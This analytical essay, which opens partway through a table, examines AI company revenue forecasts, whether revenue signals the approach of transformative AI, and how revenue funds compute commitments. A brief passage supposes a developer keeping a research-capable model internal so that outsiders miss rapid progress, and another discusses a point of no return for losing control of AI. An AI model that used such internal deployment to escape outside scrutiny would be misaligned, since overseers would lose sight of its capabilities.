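| Businesses | $2.3B | $17.4B | 7.6x |
| Agents | $0.5B | $62.6B | 125x |
| Total | $6.6B | $94.5B | 14.3x |

The total grows a little over 3x a year, but two-thirds of the final figure comes from a market that barely existed at the start. The forecast therefore assumes a new S-curve as much as a steady trend.

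FutureSearch was describing what the scenario would require, and it expected lower revenue. Gradient Flow's *OpenAI's $125B Claim* reports an updated forecast of OpenAI's revenue, apparently for 2027, that ranged from $11 billion to $70 billion with a median of $41 billion. OpenAI's run rate passed that median in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic, now the leading company by revenue, needs to grow by only about a quarter between October 2026 and mid-2027 to match the scenario. Agents have driven much of the growth, as FutureSearch supposed, though so far mostly in programming.

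AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025 to forecast several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025. One was the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Seven forecasters answered the same question on the prediction site Metaculus, in *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024). Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, scored her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and made new forecasts for 2026.

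The Information reported that Anthropic projected 2025 revenue of $2 billion in its base case and $4 billion in its optimistic case.

| Forecast | Forecast value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: leading company's run rate, mid-2027 | $100B | $81B (Anthropic) by end of October 2026 |
| AI Digest survey: three companies' run rate, end of 2025 | $16B | $30.4B |
| Metaculus: same question | $15.7B | $30.4B |
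| Cotra: same question | $17B | $30.4B |
| Cotra: same question for end of 2026 | $110B | About $131B by late autumn, without xAI |
| Anthropic: revenue in 2025 | $2B to $4B | About $4.6B |
| Anthropic: revenue growth in 2026 | 4x or less | About 7x with a quarter still to come |
| OpenAI: revenue in 2026 | $30B | $22.4B in nine months, heading for about $35B |

Almost every forecast was too low. The low forecasts in the AI Digest survey are the most surprising, because half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, which analyzed the survey, suggests that the respondents were probably more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else in the world.

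Part of their error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure, while revenue grew 4.8-fold from the true one. The outdated starting figure and the underestimated growth each account for a factor of about 1.4 in the miss, or 1.9 together, so about half of what looks like excessive caution about growth came from the starting figure.

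The table also contains fewer than eight independent pieces of evidence, because most of the misses have the same cause, the surge in Anthropic's revenue after mid-2025, and three of the eight rows concern the same question. Forecasters who all missed that surge may not be too cautious about later growth. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 has done better. Her 20th to 80th percentile range was $60 billion to $300 billion, and the result will probably fall well inside it. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, ran a new survey for 2026, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which again includes revenue among its questions.

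Company projections could be biased in either direction. A company that wants to raise money benefits from an impressive forecast, but it also benefits from beating a modest one. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive hinted at revenue of $100 billion by 2027, a year earlier than the company projected at the time (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*). OpenAI later raised its revenue forecast for the next five years by about 27% (Muppidi and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030*). The new forecast puts revenue above $280 billion in 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*), which would require growth of 1.7x a year from about $35 billion in 2026.

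The most recent error was instead an overestimate, as OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. Because of that shortfall, a newer estimate from FutureSearch may already be too high. It puts OpenAI at $63 billion to $68 billion at the end of 2026 and, with growth of 20% to 25% a quarter, at about $95 billion by June 2027. To reach $95 billion by then from $50 billion at the end of November, OpenAI would have to grow at about 3x a year.

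### Spending in older timeline models

Before AI companies had much revenue, people forecasting the arrival of transformative AI made assumptions about spending rather than revenue. Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation training a transformative model would take. It then estimated when someone would be able and willing to pay for that computation. That date depends on the price of computation, the efficiency of training methods, and how fast spending on the largest training run grows.

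Small differences in spending growth matter a great deal over long periods. If the necessary training run cost 1,000 times as much as today's largest and nothing else changed, spending would reach that level in a little over six years if it grew 3x a year, and in seventeen years if it grew 1.5x a year.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provided another set of inputs. It brought together 169 forecasters, 80 of them superforecasters, meaning people with a record of accurate predictions. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports what happened when the organisers replaced some of Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' median forecasts and kept her estimate of the computation needed:

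| Chance that enough computation is affordable | Cotra's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | About 8% | About 3% |
| By 2050 | About 46% | About 20% |

The lower figures reflect all the replaced inputs together, so slower spending growth may explain only part of the gap. They also depend on the rest of Cotra's model, so they are not the superforecasters' own predictions about transformative AI. The superforecasters stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI's revenue for all of 2022 was $28 million, so the forecasters had almost no sales from which to judge how much developers would be able to spend.

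### Three paths from late 2026

Three paths for the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, all starting from about $131 billion in late 2026, show how far the assumptions diverge. On the fast path, the growth factor stays at 3x. The slowing path follows the sequence You and Bye describe. On the stalled path, today's markets are nearly full and no large new one opens.

| Path | Yearly growth factors | Late 2027 | Late 2028 | Late 2029 | Late 2030 |
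|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3x every year | $393B | $1.2T | $3.5T | $10.6T |
| Slowing | 3x, 2x, 1.5x, 1.3x | $393B | $786B | $1.2T | $1.5T |
| Stalled | 1.2x every year | $157B | $189B | $226B | $272B |

The paths are illustrations and have no probabilities attached. The starting figure mixes two accounting methods, adding Anthropic's gross revenue to OpenAI's net revenue. Using net revenue for both would lower it by 5%, to about $125 billion, and would lower every later figure by the same percentage.

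By late 2030, revenue on the fast path equals about 9% of today's world economy, compared with 1.3% on the slowing path and 0.2% on the stalled one. The slowing path still starts with fast growth. In its first year, two companies triple their combined revenue of $131 billion, whereas Epoch found no company above $10 billion that had done much better than double. Growth of 1.3x a year, the median for companies going from $10 billion to $100 billion, would lead to about $374 billion in 2030, which is much closer to the stalled path than to the slowing one. On the stalled path, however, the two companies' combined revenue in 2030 is less than OpenAI forecasts for itself.

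The slowing path might not require better models after 2027. You and Bye argue that if capabilities and revenue grow quickly for another year and combined revenue passes $300 billion, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if progress then stops, because businesses will keep finding uses for the models they have.

Revenue in 2027 should show whether growth has stalled, but not whether it is on the fast path or the slowing one, because revenue triples that year on both. By mid-2028, revenue would be about $680 billion on the fast path and $560 billion on the slowing one, a gap small enough to be hidden by errors in press reports. Published accounts could reveal the difference sooner if OpenAI has also gone public by then.

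## Revenue as a measure of how close transformative AI is

Using a revenue forecast to predict when AI will reach a particular milestone requires assuming how much AI companies will be earning at that point. Several forecasters have tried this by choosing a revenue figure that would go with very capable AI and extending the growth trend to find the date when revenue reaches it.

### From $100 billion to $10 trillion

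Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave a short version of the argument in early 2026:

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown 10x a year for three years, to about $10 billion a year at the end of 2025, and it may keep growing at that rate.
2. When AGI arrives, the leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.
3. AGI will therefore arrive between the end of 2026, when Anthropic reaches $100 billion, and the end of 2028, when it reaches $10 trillion.

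Larsen uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) here to mean AI that contributes so much to AI research that removing it would slow the research more than removing the humans would. He is fairly comfortable with the revenue range because revenue reflects what AI does in the real world, whereas it is hard to know which benchmark score would amount to AGI. He is less sure about the growth rate and expects it to fall at some point.

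The premise of tenfold growth nearly held for its first year. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, and it needed to reach $90 billion to $100 billion by the end of December. In October, investors who had met the company said it expected $110 billion by the end of December, according to a Reuters report cited in 虎嗅网's *AI交易，增速开始不及预期* (2026), a Chinese business article.

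But most of that growth came before August. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, estimated from quarterly totals that Anthropic's revenue barely grew between July and September. Even with October's jump, the run rate grew at only about 2.4x a year from the end of July to the end of October. Another year at that pace would bring it to about $195 billion, compared with $810 billion if it grew tenfold.

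Investors and bankers also expect much slower growth than Larsen's trend. Anthropic's bankers were suggesting 2028 revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion, according to a Reuters report relayed by Live in the Future (2026). If the run rate rose from $1 trillion to $10 trillion during that year, Anthropic would book about $3.9 trillion, roughly twenty times the bankers' figure. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor known for valuing companies, expects $100 billion over the next twelve months and $1 trillion in ten years. He calls even that target fragile in Asianet Newsable's *‘Dean Of Valuation’ Aswath Damodaran Trims His Anthropic IPO View*. His forecast implies growth of about 1.3x a year over the last nine of those years. At that rate Anthropic would not reach $10 trillion until about 2045, and Larsen's two-year window for AGI would stretch to nearly eighteen years.

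To grow its revenue tenfold in a year while its compute triples, Anthropic would also have to earn 3.3 times as much from each unit of compute. It earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures in 虎嗅网. If the cost of each unit stayed the same, it would have to earn about $5.70 per dollar after one year and $19 after two. Customers might pay that much for AI that could replace a professional, but competition from other developers would make such margins hard to keep.

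### What a $10 trillion company would show

Annual revenue of $100 billion, the lower end of Larsen's range, is weak evidence of AGI. Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year. Larsen's defenders answer that Walmart mostly captures spending that would have gone to other shops, while AI companies sell something new. But AI companies also replace existing services. Anthropic's revenue is also already close to $100 billion.

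For the upper end, Larsen reasons that if one company earned about a tenth of today's world GDP, the whole AI industry would probably earn between 50% and 100% of today's world GDP. This assumes that the leading company has only about 10–20% of the market. In August 2026, Anthropic's revenue run rate of $65 billion was about a third of the $200 billion that Exponential View estimated for generative AI. At that share, a company earning $10 trillion would imply a market of about $30 trillion, or a quarter of today's world GDP. That would still be an enormous change, but it would leave more room for work that AI can't do.

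Critics also point out that the world already spends very large sums on engineering, medical and legal expertise, so an AI that was excellent at those jobs and mediocre at research might earn $10 trillion if businesses had ten years to adopt it. Some supporters of the argument accept this and limit their claim to the next few years. They argue that a slightly better version of today's AI could not reach $10 trillion by 2029, because companies would not have time to build products around it and reorganise whole industries, whereas an AI that could simply take over a professional's job might. Reaching $10 trillion slowly would therefore be much weaker evidence about AGI than reaching it quickly.

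Others call the argument circular. If AI revenue could reach $10 trillion a year only with AGI, anyone who expects that revenue by 2028 must already expect AGI by 2028. This is a good objection to treating future revenue as evidence, since nobody has observed it yet, but it doesn't apply to past revenue. Three years of tenfold growth are more likely if AI is rapidly learning to do most kinds of work than if it is close to its limits. How much more likely depends on whether other explanations fit the growth as well. For example, if coding agents opened one large market that is now filling up, the same growth could have happened without AGI being near.

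### Greenblatt's version

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, made a similar extrapolation to a more clearly defined milestone, when AI accounts for 20% of US GDP. He started with AI companies earning $20 billion a year, assumed that half of it came from the United States, and projected that revenue would triple every year. He also guessed that AI adds ten times as much to GDP as its developers earn, because most of the benefit goes to their customers. Twenty percent of US GDP is about $6 trillion, so US AI revenue would have to reach $600 billion a year. Growing from $10 billion to $600 billion at that rate takes a little under four years, so he estimated that AI would reach the milestone in the first half of 2029.

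The same calculation gives late 2028 for the combined OpenAI and Anthropic run rate of $131 billion, half of it American. Revenue would reach the required level in late 2029 on the slowing path from the previous section, and in about 2039 on the stalled path.

Greenblatt doesn't much like this way of forecasting. He thinks growth will probably slow because capabilities stall, investors lose interest, chip factories run out of capacity, or AI turns out to be useful mainly in a few industries. He says it could also speed up, for instance if AI becomes good enough to help businesses adopt it. His assumption that AI adds ten times as much to GDP as developers earn is also a guess. If it adds only three times as much, the required revenue rises to $2 trillion and the forecast date is about a year later.

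He gave about a 35% chance that revenue would grow at least exponentially until it reached his milestone before 2030. He thinks the extrapolation mainly shows that enormous change within four years is plausible. It can't rule out a much later date, because the trend could break at any time.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes an even simpler calculation. Frontier developers were earning about $20 billion a year, and if that revenue kept growing 4.1x a year, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters gave this some weight but preferred to forecast capabilities directly, noting that revenue trends change often and that nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

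### Forecasting revenue from capabilities

In August 2026 the group found a way to include revenue in its model of AI capabilities. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses revenue to help forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, meaning AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

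They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The leading developer's revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points the ECI has risen. The method has three steps:

1. Fit revenue as an exponential function of the ECI.
2. Guess how much the leading developer will be earning when the Automated Coder first exists, and use the fitted function to find the ECI score that goes with that revenue.
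3. Use the rest of the model to forecast when AI will reach that score.

With the historical relationship, the number of ECI points still to go is:

points = 15 × log₁₀(T / R₀)

where R₀ is the leading developer's revenue today and T is its revenue when the Automated Coder arrives.

Suppose, for illustration, that T is $1 trillion. Anthropic's $81 billion would have to grow about twelvefold, which corresponds to a rise of 16.4 points on the ECI. The frontier was rising by about 15 points a year in August, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about 1.1 years at that rate. It would take 1.6 years if a shortage of data centres slowed the rise to 10 points a year, or 0.8 years if AI sped up its own development and the ECI rose by 20 points a year. A simple extrapolation of revenue over time can't account for such changes, which is the main reason to use the ECI.

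If the ECI rises 15 points a year, its historical relationship with revenue implies that revenue grows 10x a year. The AI Futures Project assumes that revenue is currently growing 5x to 7x a year, because some of the past growth probably had causes other than better models. Developers can also raise revenue by using more of their compute for customers or by charging more for each unit of it. A company that used to devote a fifth of its compute to customers and now devotes three-fifths could have tripled its revenue with no improvement in its models, but it can't triple that share again. The relationship between revenue and the ECI might also not be exponential, even with everything else held constant. The AI Futures Project chose the lower growth rate by judgment, without estimating the effect of each cause.

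### How much the threshold matters

If revenue grows by a constant factor g each year, the time it takes to reach a threshold T is:

t = ln(T / R₀) / ln(g)

Revenue would grow from $81 billion to $1 trillion by December 2027 (1.1 years) at 10x annual growth, or by May 2028 (1.6 years) at 5x. This difference is small for a forecast of this kind.

The threshold is much more uncertain. If the right figure is $10 trillion rather than $1 trillion, the date is ln(10) / ln(g) years later, and if it is $100 billion, the date is earlier by the same amount.

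| Yearly growth factor | Years from $81B to $1T | Shift if the threshold is wrong by a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.1 | 1.0 year |
| 7x | 1.3 | 1.2 years |
| 5x | 1.6 | 1.4 years |
| 3x | 2.3 | 2.1 years |
| 2x | 3.6 | 3.3 years |
| 1.3x | 9.6 | 8.8 years |

When revenue is growing very quickly, a bad guess about the threshold changes the forecast date only slightly, which is why Larsen could allow a hundredfold range for the threshold and still get a window of only two years. At 2x a year, the same range covers more than six and a half years. Slower growth therefore makes the forecast both later and less precise.

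Accounting differences matter far less. Subtracting the share that cloud providers keep would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 8%, which would delay the date by less than three weeks if revenue grows 5x a year.

### Revenue and coding speed-up

The AI Futures Project gives more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' coding at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the August update, estimated uplift at 2x and assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months. The Automated Coder would arrive when uplift reaches about 20x, so the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the arrival in May 2028.

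The authors prefer uplift to revenue partly because it measures coding ability more directly, and partly because they have a better idea of what value corresponds to the Automated Coder. Their full model puts the median at 32x rather than 20x, but using 32x delays Kokotajlo's date by only about three and a half months.

The present level of uplift, however, is much harder to measure than revenue. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x in one study, but thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of about 4x in an April 2026 survey. Starting Kokotajlo's calculation from 1.2x gives 33 months, and starting from 4x gives 13. Forecasters who use uplift therefore tend to be less sure of the current level than of the milestone, whereas those who use revenue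 know the current level roughly and have to guess the milestone.

Revenue and uplift can also give very different impressions of progress. In a discussion of *AI 2027* on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic noted that, by the forecasters' own scoring, revenue was at 80% of the level predicted for that date and uplift at only 17%. Revenue later overtook the prediction. Part of the gap arose because the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of how much uplift there was when the scenario began. Still, revenue alone would have suggested at the time that the scenario was nearly on schedule, while uplift suggested that AI was speeding up programmers much less than predicted.

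Despite this, forecasts based on revenue, uplift and METR's coding tests gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had made each forecast, because the same people chose the uncertain inputs for all three. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, though they tried to choose them before looking at the results. Even with similar results from the three methods, their overall median dates ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Eli Lifland.

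### Is revenue better than benchmarks?

People who favour revenue say it is harder to game than test scores. A developer can train a model to do well on a particular test without making it much more useful, but it is harder to persuade thousands of businesses to keep paying for a model that doesn't help them. A developer can still inflate its revenue for a while by charging less than its costs.

They also say that revenue has a natural endpoint. Once AI earns an amount comparable to world GDP, it must be doing a large part of the world's work. Benchmarks often have no such endpoint. For example, METR's widely used time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. Lifland and colleagues say it is unclear which time horizon, if any finite one, would correspond to the Automated Coder.

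But GDP provides an endpoint only for a late stage, when AI already does most of the economy's work. A company might automate its own programming when AI revenue is 0.1% of world GDP or when it is 5%, and GDP doesn't help to predict which. For the milestones that matter most to people worried about losing control of AI, revenue has the same problem as time horizons, which is that we don't know what threshold corresponds to each milestone.

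Sceptics also point out that no earlier fast-growing company came anywhere near the size of the world economy. If AI follows that pattern, its revenue will never get there either. Supporters reply that AI could in principle do any job a person can, so it need not run out of markets as other products do. This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on a claim about what AI will be able to do, which is what the revenue trend was meant to predict.

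The results also depend on which company's revenue one extrapolates. At the 3.4x a year that Epoch estimated for OpenAI in February, the company would take more than four years to grow from $50 billion to $10 trillion. At 10x a year, Anthropic would take about two years. Extrapolating both trends also implies that Anthropic's revenue will soon be far higher than OpenAI's, even though OpenAI grew slightly faster in the third quarter of 2026.

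Using revenue to judge how broadly useful AI is becoming, without trying to predict a date for AGI, avoids some of these problems. Most companies find one successful product and then grow more slowly. If an AI developer kept more than doubling its revenue each year after passing $100 billion, that would suggest that better models were repeatedly creating new products people wanted. Such growth would be good evidence that AI was becoming more broadly useful. Anthropic's revenue should provide a test of this in 2027.

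### Three hard cases

#### A powerful model that nobody can buy

Anthropic began using its Claude Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026 and released it on 7 April, according to the AI Futures Project. During those six weeks, all of the company's sales came from other models. Revenue that is growing 10x a year grows about 30% in six weeks, so a delay of this length makes little difference to the forecast.

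A longer delay could hide rapid progress from outsiders. Suppose a developer builds a model that can do most AI research and decides that using it to develop the next model is worth more than selling it. The developer might also take compute away from customers to run more copies. Its revenue would then stop growing or fall just as its models were improving fastest, and an outsider watching sales would conclude that progress had slowed. Internal measures, such as uplift, would be much more likely to reveal the acceleration.

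#### A price war

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, so it can fall while AI does more work. If the price of a task falls by 90% and customers buy five times as many tasks, revenue halves. 虎嗅网 attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the second half of 2026 partly to cheap open models from Chinese developers. It also cites competition from OpenAI and large customers' use of their own tools. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer may pay its developer nothing.

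Revenue can still be a good measure when prices fall. Prices fell steeply in 2025 and 2026 while revenue multiplied, so the past relationship between revenue and the ECI already includes large price cuts. Revenue would become misleading if prices started falling faster and usage didn't rise enough to make up for it. If competition cut the revenue that goes with a given capability to a tenth of what forecasters expected, their revenue threshold would be ten times too high. With revenue growing at 3x a year, the Automated Coder would then exist about two years before the forecast date.

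#### Lucrative but narrow products

Revenue can also make AI look more capable than it is. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check appears to be about twenty times as long as on METR's tests. The author had expected it to be only about four times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the time horizon appears to be a third to a half as long as on METR's tests. These estimates imply that AI can handle tasks forty to sixty times as long when the work is easy to check as it can in the ordinary work of an AI company.

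A developer could earn a great deal from work that is easy to check. Customers would pay for AI that rewrites large programs and tests the result, even if it had poor judgment about which experiment to run next. Rapid revenue growth would then be weak evidence of how soon AI could take over research. Benchmarks can mislead in the same way if they contain too many tasks that are easy to check, but their designers can see and change the mix of tasks. Outsiders often don't know what customers use AI for, so a breakdown of revenue by type of work would be much more informative than the total.

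### Decisive events before economic effects

In 2020, before AI companies had significant sales, Kokotajlo argued against using GDP to judge how close dangerous AI was. He said that what matters is the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risk. That point could come before AI has any obvious effect on economic growth. An AI might become good at research, hacking or persuasion well before companies had rebuilt their businesses around it, and those abilities could be enough to decide who controls the future.

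The argument applies less strongly to revenue than to GDP. A developer's sales can rise within weeks of a new release, but businesses may take years to become measurably more productive. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown enormously, yet their combined revenue is still only about a thousandth of the world economy, so anyone waiting for an effect on GDP would have missed most of the change so far.

But customers can't pay for a model until they have access to it. If the decisive step is a company handing its research over to AI, that can happen without any sales and without the rest of the economy changing first. Kokotajlo can therefore use revenue to help forecast the Automated Coder and, without contradiction, reject the idea that the economy will give a clear warning before it is too late. Weak sales are poor evidence that powerful AI is far away, even though strong sales may be a reason to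 think it is close.

### The November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply three months after it introduced the revenue method. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly cite a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

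Their summary does not list revenue among its methods. They extrapolate AI's skill at choosing research directions, the speed-up employees report, the share of Anthropic's research that AI does, and the extra speed-up per ECI point. They also use a simple model of AI improving itself, and they rerun their main model, keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate.

Revenue may still affect the new dates indirectly. The rerun uses the main model's existing settings, and in August each author's forecast combined simulations based on revenue with others based on uplift and time horizons. But any simulation that did not match METR's estimate was discarded, whichever method it came from, so the effect is probably small.

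The update was written in a hurry and does not say that revenue has been rejected as a measure. Leaving it out made sense for the question the update addressed. Revenue was useful in August as an indirect sign of how good AI was at coding, but by November there was an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research itself. That estimate is very uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, but it addresses the question much more directly than revenue does.

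The two kinds of evidence also conflicted that autumn. Anthropic's revenue was growing more slowly than in the spring. OpenAI's grew quickly in the third quarter, but its run rate was reportedly about the same at the end of November as two months earlier. A simple extrapolation from this slowdown would put AGI further away, but the forecasters moved their dates earlier.

Both could be right if the fastest progress was happening in models customers could not yet use. In that case, revenue growth should pick up once those models go on sale. If they come out in 2027 and the ECI rises quickly but revenue doesn't, sales have stopped being a good guide to capabilities. If neither rises quickly, METR's estimate was probably too high.

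## How revenue pays for computing power

Even if revenue is a poor guide to AI's capabilities, it can speed up AI progress, because developers spend much of it on compute. Premise 2 of the causal argument is that growing revenue raises this spending. Whether it does depends on whether someone else would have paid for the compute anyway, and on whether there is more compute to buy.

### The budget

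A developer's budget for research and training over any period is:

research and training = revenue + outside capital − cost of serving customers − other costs

Outside capital here means the investors' and lenders' money that the company spends during the period. Other costs include marketing, administration and the cut that cloud partners take. The equation is true by definition, so it can't show that revenue raises research spending. An extra dollar of sales could replace a dollar from investors, or be spent entirely on serving the customer who paid it.

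In the first half of 2026, the revenue Anthropic had left after paying for serving, partner fees and marketing covered about 94% of its spending on research, training and administration, up from about 1% a year earlier. It had 66% of its $16.3 billion revenue left, or about $10.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Hindustan Times gives its operating loss as $693 million, so it must have spent about $11.4 billion on research, training and administration. A year earlier, it had only 2% of its revenue left after the same costs and made an operating loss of $2.1 billion. The 94% and 1% figures are approximate because operating costs include items that use no cash, such as shares given to staff.

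Anthropic's research depended almost entirely on outside capital in early 2025 but hardly at all a year later. Zvi notes that by the end of June 2026, the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

### Paying with expected revenue

A developer can also pay for compute with money from investors who expect its sales to grow. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, OpenAI was finishing a funding round in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which is 25 times its run rate of $50 billion a year. At that valuation, selling 2% of the company would raise $25 billion, or half a year's revenue. If slower growth led investors to halve OpenAI's valuation, the same 2% would raise $12.5 billion, even if sales had not fallen. The amount of compute a developer can buy with investors' money therefore depends on how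 fast its revenue is growing as well as how large it is.

Suppliers act on expected revenue too. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Much of the compute that arrives in 2027 therefore depends on what Anthropic and its suppliers expected in 2025 and 2026. Some suppliers borrow to buy the chips. Amazon and Google both sell compute to Anthropic and own shares in it.

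AI companies' outside capital can't keep growing as fast as it has. Heninger and Kidd (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, found that total capital raised was growing 2.2x a year at OpenAI, 3.3x at xAI and 3.5x at Anthropic. If those trends continued, the three companies would have raised about $780 billion by July 2027, more than 60% of all the venture capital under management in the United States. By 2030 they would have raised $23 trillion, compared with $14.3 trillion in the world's sovereign wealth funds, and by 2033 more than all the wealth in the world.

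Anthropic has since exceeded its trend, which implied about $80 billion by mid-2026. Companies can also raise money outside venture capital, as Anthropic did by selling shares to the public. But the calculation shows that revenue will very likely have to pay for most of any growth in compute that continues into the 2030s.

### Two companies in the same quarter

OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Anthropic spent about $1.03 for every dollar, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion.

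This comparison makes OpenAI look better because its figure is adjusted and Anthropic's is not. An adjusted figure excludes costs that management considers unrepresentative or that use no cash. OpenAI's figure excludes $2.6 billion in stock-based pay, according to Kommersant's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. Anthropic's operating loss includes a $2 billion charge for matching donations. Anthropic's adjusted margin was 15%, a profit of about $2.5 billion.

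| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10B | $17B |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.9B | About +$2.5B |
| Adjusted spending per dollar earned | $2.09 | $0.85 |
| Operating result with excluded costs put back | About −$13.5B | −$0.6B |
| Spending per dollar earned with those costs | About $2.35 | $1.03 |

The two companies may not exclude exactly the same items, but no plausible difference in definitions would close a gap this large.

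Business Today reports that OpenAI's adjusted margin improved from −150% in the second quarter to −109% in the third. Its loss still grew, because costs rose by about $4.1 billion while revenue rose by about $3.3 billion. OpenAI spent the extra revenue and some additional outside capital. This is what we would expect if premise 2 is true, although OpenAI might have raised its spending even without the extra revenue.

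### What the companies have promised to pay

Developers have signed contracts for far more compute than today's sales can pay for. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reported that a confidential draft of the company's prospectus included at least $518 billion of spending over a decade across six deals. Anthropic could largely cancel one of those deals, worth up to $84.5 billion.

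The figure in the public prospectus is much higher. It was $895.4 billion in the 2 November version, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, and about $900.9 billion in the 10 November version, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). About half of the latest total is rent on leases that had not begun by the end of September. Anthropic had also enlarged several of the original deals. The total leaves out $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic plans to spend on Google's chips and more than $20 billion on AMD's, because those agreements have no fixed dollar amount.

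The largest contracts differ mainly in how easily Anthropic can leave them:

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161B | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Google | About $121B | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5B | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110B | 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
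| Microsoft | At least $45B | 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |

Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments equals about eleven years of revenue at October's run rate of $81 billion. Only about $69.8 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If sales stayed at October's rate, they would cover that year's payments and leave about $11 billion for staff and everything else. Payments in later years are harder to cover. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five compute deals with the largest stated amounts will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026) concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments.

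OpenAI's plans are harder to check. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed compute contracts, mostly with Oracle and Microsoft, using suppliers' filings and company announcements. That is more than fourteen years of revenue at OpenAI's November run rate. For $688 billion of the total, the documents don't show whether OpenAI can cancel. The total also counts some contracts at their upper limits, which OpenAI may never reach.

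### Where each growth path stops covering the bill

Together, the two companies have promised about $1.6 trillion. If they paid this evenly over eight years, they would pay about $200 billion a year. Their combined revenue passes that amount in spring 2027 on the fast and slowing paths, but not until spring 2029 on the stalled path.

Nobody has published a combined figure for Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute spending, but $100 billion a year is a reasonable guess for late 2026. Anthropic was spending at a rate of $39 billion a year in the third quarter. OpenAI's costs, excluding stock-based compensation, were running at about $84 billion a year, and if 70% of that was compute, it was spending about $59 billion. The total will probably grow because developers keep signing new contracts. Anthropic's compute spending in the second quarter of 2026 was four times what it had been a year earlier.

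The table starts from this guess and from the combined run rate of $131 billion. It gives the date when the compute bill overtakes revenue on each path:

| Yearly growth of the compute bill | Fast path | Slowing path | Stalled path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Not by late 2030 | Not by late 2030 | Early 2028 |
| 2x | Not by late 2030 | Autumn 2030 | Mid-2027 |
| 3x | Not by late 2030 | Mid-2028 | Early 2027 |
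| 4x | Late 2027 | Late 2027 | Early 2027 |

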